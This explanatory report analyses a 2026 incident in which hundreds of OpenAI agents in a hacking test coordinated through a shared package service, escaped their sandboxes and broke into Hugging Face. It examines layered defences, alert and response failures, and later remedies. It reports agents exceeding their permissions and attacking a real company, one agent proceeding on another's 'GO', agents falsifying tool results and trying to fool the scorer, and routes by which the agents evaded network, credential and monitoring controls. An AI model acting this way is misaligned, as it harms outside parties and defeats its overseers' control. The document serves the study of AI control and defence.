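One token could delete both PocketOS's database and its backups, so the backups were not an independent layer of protection. Nobody can directly observe a one-in-a-million failure rate, so a company calculates it by multiplying the failure rates of its layers, which assumes that the layers fail independently.

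### The test at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but hundreds of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face.

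Most of what outsiders know about the safeguards comes from OpenAI's own technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, gives an outside view of the agents. The three spent six days at OpenAI, analysing about 1,300 transcripts and the messages agents had sent each other. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well the safeguards had worked, and they concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July.

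About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, they worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

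The table shows how each layer performed. The package service is the proxy mentioned earlier, through which agents installed software.

| Layer | What it stopped or caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Container and virtual machine | Little, because agents first reached the internet without breaking out | Two agents took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes on 9 July, and others got from a container to the machine beneath it on 19 July |
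| Outbound network control | A direct connection on 9 July by an agent that had taken over its virtual machine | Requests that the package service made on agents' behalf, from 26 May and again from 8 July |
| Shared package service | Three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt it | Messages between agents from 12 May, and agents with administrator rights from 26 June and again from 13 July |
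| Credentials | Attempts to regain administrator rights on 9 July | Messages that agents posted with a login they all shared, and 14 working Hugging Face credentials that an agent found online on 10 July |
| Alerts | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | The break-in at Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July |
| Human response | The package service, which staff took offline on 5 July, and the tests, which they began stopping on 19 July | Activity that a team saw in late May, and the 27 June alert, after which the test continued |

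The outbound control blocked the connection on 9 July, but the agent then got out through the package service. OpenAI's network therefore lacked complete mediation.

### Failures to notice and failures to act

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw both an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the later incident did not know about the board or understand its significance.

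On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package service. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had created an administrator account. They took the service offline, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the routes they knew about and brought up a clean copy, which also erased the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. An agent was on the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

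People had the information in late May and on 27 June but did not stop the agents. Their diagnosis on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, was largely correct, so a more sensitive alarm would have added little. In July people responded quickly, but they treated the problem as a compromised server and left the agents free to look for another way through.

Detection failed between 8 and 19 July. No alert led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack had ended, and it concerned unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI.

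The two kinds of failure need different remedies, because

chance of stopping an agent = chance of detecting it × chance that someone acts.

If alarms catch 90% of bad runs and staff stop half of those in time, staff stop 45% of all bad runs. Perfect alarms would raise this only to 50%, while staff who stopped 90% of the caught runs in time would raise it to 81%.

Even on 19 July, responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine outside their container and created another administrator account.

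OpenAI still did not know about its part in the other incident. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI wrote to ask, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about revoking some credentials OpenAI had found. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that this was the same incident when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because OpenAI learned of the breach a week late.

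### How Hugging Face caught the agents

Hugging Face had to stop intruding agents it knew nothing about. It later recovered records of about 17,600 actions they took from 9 to 13 July. Most of these actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports, but the agents could replace a failed approach very quickly. They first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of Saturday, 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

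Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sort the company's security signals, and that a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. Some of the remaining agents then told each other that their access no longer worked. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend response had been a weak point.

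When the defenders tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers.

The defences were only part of the reason the attack ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs.

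### The common causes

OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes, a network block and restricted logins, but all of these layers made an exception for the package service. Agents could write to it, every agent could see what others had left there, and the service could reach the internet. Many agents also used the same login, so if one found a way to misuse it, the others could misuse it the same way. In the formula above, a flaw in this service is the shared cause *c*. Isolating each sandbox more strongly would have changed little while the service remained.

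The stored secrets created another dependency. On 19 July, agents read 956 of them, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which raised that day's alert. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the monitoring as well as the barriers, so a company should store them separately from its other secrets.

The agents' own judgement was also a layer, and it was no more independent than the others. Most agents ran on the same model, so they tended to make the same choice. METR examined 533 agents that were active on the message board around the time of the attack and found that over 90% took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent paused because it had no permission to harm a real company, then continued when another agent posted "GO", although no person had authorised anything.

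A few agents refused, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical". Their refusals did not protect Hugging Face, because an attack needs only some willing participants. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of being willing, a group of a hundred would have a 63% chance of containing at least one willing agent. A safeguard that relies on every agent behaving well therefore gets weaker as the number of agents grows.

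### What cooperation does to limits on single agents

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. This cooperation undermined several kinds of limit that apply to one agent at a time.

Because agents worked together, a cap on each agent's effort no longer limited the total effort spent on a goal. The agent that founded the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of others. If 1,200 agents may each work for eight hours, together they can spend 9,600 hours, more than a year, on one problem.

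The prospect of failing a task no longer deterred agents either. Some agents looked for others that had little budget left and persuaded them to try risky experiments. An experiment could ruin the persuaded agent's task, but the rest of the group learned from the result.

Ending a run did not remove what the agent had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access.

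Cooperation also changes the arithmetic of layers. OpenAI argues that a group of agents facing several independent controls has to get past all of them simultaneously. This is true only if a layer that one agent breaks is whole again when the next agent arrives. Suppose each of three layers stops 99 attempts in 100:

- An agent that always starts from the outside gets through all three once in 1,000,000 attempts. If 20,000 isolated agents try once each, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 2%.
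- If agents can pass on every success, they need an average of 100 attempts for each layer, or 300 in total.

OpenAI had started at least tens of thousands of agents. For layers to remain useful, a company has to stop agents from building on earlier successes in getting past them. It can give every run a fresh copy of any service it uses, replace credentials between runs, and repair a broken layer before letting any run continue. Where agents share a channel, limits on money, effort and access should apply to the whole group, as in the shared irreversibility budget.

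But groups are easier to notice than single agents. When OpenAI copied the relevant part of the package service on 20 July, it held about 20 million files and folders. METR's impression was that fewer than 5% came from legitimate use. A simple alarm on the volume of new entries might have caught this without anyone having to foresee a message board.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test, moved research agents into small virtual machines, at first without any outgoing network access, and removed the package service from their environment. Its longer-term plan includes these changes:

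- Two separate network blocks, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding group of servers, so that an agent that takes over its sandbox still can't connect.
- Virtual machines for all high-risk or untrusted code that models write.
- Deception-based tripwires, which work like the honeytokens described earlier, and automated programs that test whether controls respond.
- Automated tests in which OpenAI's own models try to break its security invariants.
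- Monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions in all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds a deadline for human responders. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

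This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. If the 19 July alert had counted as severe, the deadline would have passed at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

These measures take a lot of computing power and delay training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic later paused some training too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

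The new layers may still fail for the same reason. Two network blocks are independent only if no single credential controls both. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the service that manages permissions in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI says it is adding controls to prevent agents and compromised services from changing their own network limits. The automated tests have a similar weakness, because a model may overlook the same flaws as the people or models that built the system. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and acknowledges that it could not rule out deception by the model.

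### What tests after the fact can support

OpenAI makes three claims about what its other safeguards would have done:

- Its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.
- With the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100.
- In preliminary tests, its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

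The claim about monitors is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had first used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they should recognise this attack. The result doesn't show how often they would catch a different one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many other alerts the team would have had to review. Anthropic's similar check was less reassuring, because one of the company's newer monitors would have missed one of Anthropic's own incidents.

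Agents might also behave differently when monitored. METR found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (7%) contained tool results that an agent had falsified, though all the cases it saw were small experiments. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, so the two accounts may concern different records. The agents tried to fool the scorer but did not try to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning would be less useful if the agent disguised it.

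Paging the security team also does not by itself stop an attack. Staff had received an alert on 27 June, so the claim that monitoring would have prevented the break-in depends as much on the new 30-minute rule as on the monitor.

The hundredfold reduction is harder to apply. OpenAI left out some of its usual protections because they would have hidden what the models could do, and it will want to measure those capabilities again. A reduction also protects less when agents cooperate. If a hundredfold reduction had left seven attackers instead of 700, one of them could still have posted a way in for others to use.

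A stronger test would mix attacks the monitor's developers have never seen with a large amount of ordinary work, and count both missed attacks and false alarms. It should also run until somebody stops the agent, because the response failed at that step in June.

### The second pause

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again after an incident that nobody had tuned safeguards for. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had escaped from a sandbox the previous weekend, and that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. This appears to be the incident Green describes, in which an agent reached a remote chatbot.

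OpenAI had also just disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some agents found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, and that others reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. All the information was already public. OpenAI paused training and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It expected to pause again.

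The September escape is evidence that the summer's changes had not solved the problem, although OpenAI had not finished introducing them. OpenAI responded faster this time, pausing within about a week of the escape. Earlier, almost eight weeks had passed between the first sighting of forbidden internet access in May and the end of the tests in July.

### Ordinary security or unforeseen routes?

On one reading, ordinary security practice would have prevented the attack. Many of the failures have standard remedies: separate logins for separate users, no internet route through a shared service, prompt fixes for known flaws, and a rule to stop a test when its agents are exploring the company's network. The flaw that let agents out of a container on 19 July was already public. Above all, OpenAI could have stopped the tests on 27 June without any new technology.

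The other reading of the attack is that capable agents will keep finding routes nobody foresaw. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got through by finding several flaws in the package service that its developer did not know about. After staff closed the known routes in early July, agents found another in less than two days. They then broke into a company with its own security team and working defences.

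The evidence favours the first reading as an explanation of what happened in July. The unknown flaws mattered so much because they were all in one service that connected the agents to each other and to the internet. The second reading is a better guide to which remedies last. In early July, OpenAI blocked particular routes. This worked like a blocklist, so it failed as soon as agents found a route that was not on it. On 20 July, OpenAI removed the service, which closed every route through it, including undiscovered ones.

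That approach also has limits, because agents need some connections to do useful work, and the September escape happened after the service was gone. Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, thought OpenAI's new measures were probably enough for current models if implemented well, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Implementing them well is hard, since agents acted on real outside systems during 2026 tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

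How much a company should worry about unforeseen routes depends on what it runs. A purchasing agent is unlikely to search for unknown flaws if it uses a public model with the provider's filters on and only a few copies are running. Separate credentials and a strict network block should cover most of its risk. A developer that starts tens of thousands of copies of an unreleased hacking model should assume that at least one layer has a flaw and that one copy will find it. The developer therefore needs another layer that the flaw doesn't affect, and someone with the authority to stop every copy at once.
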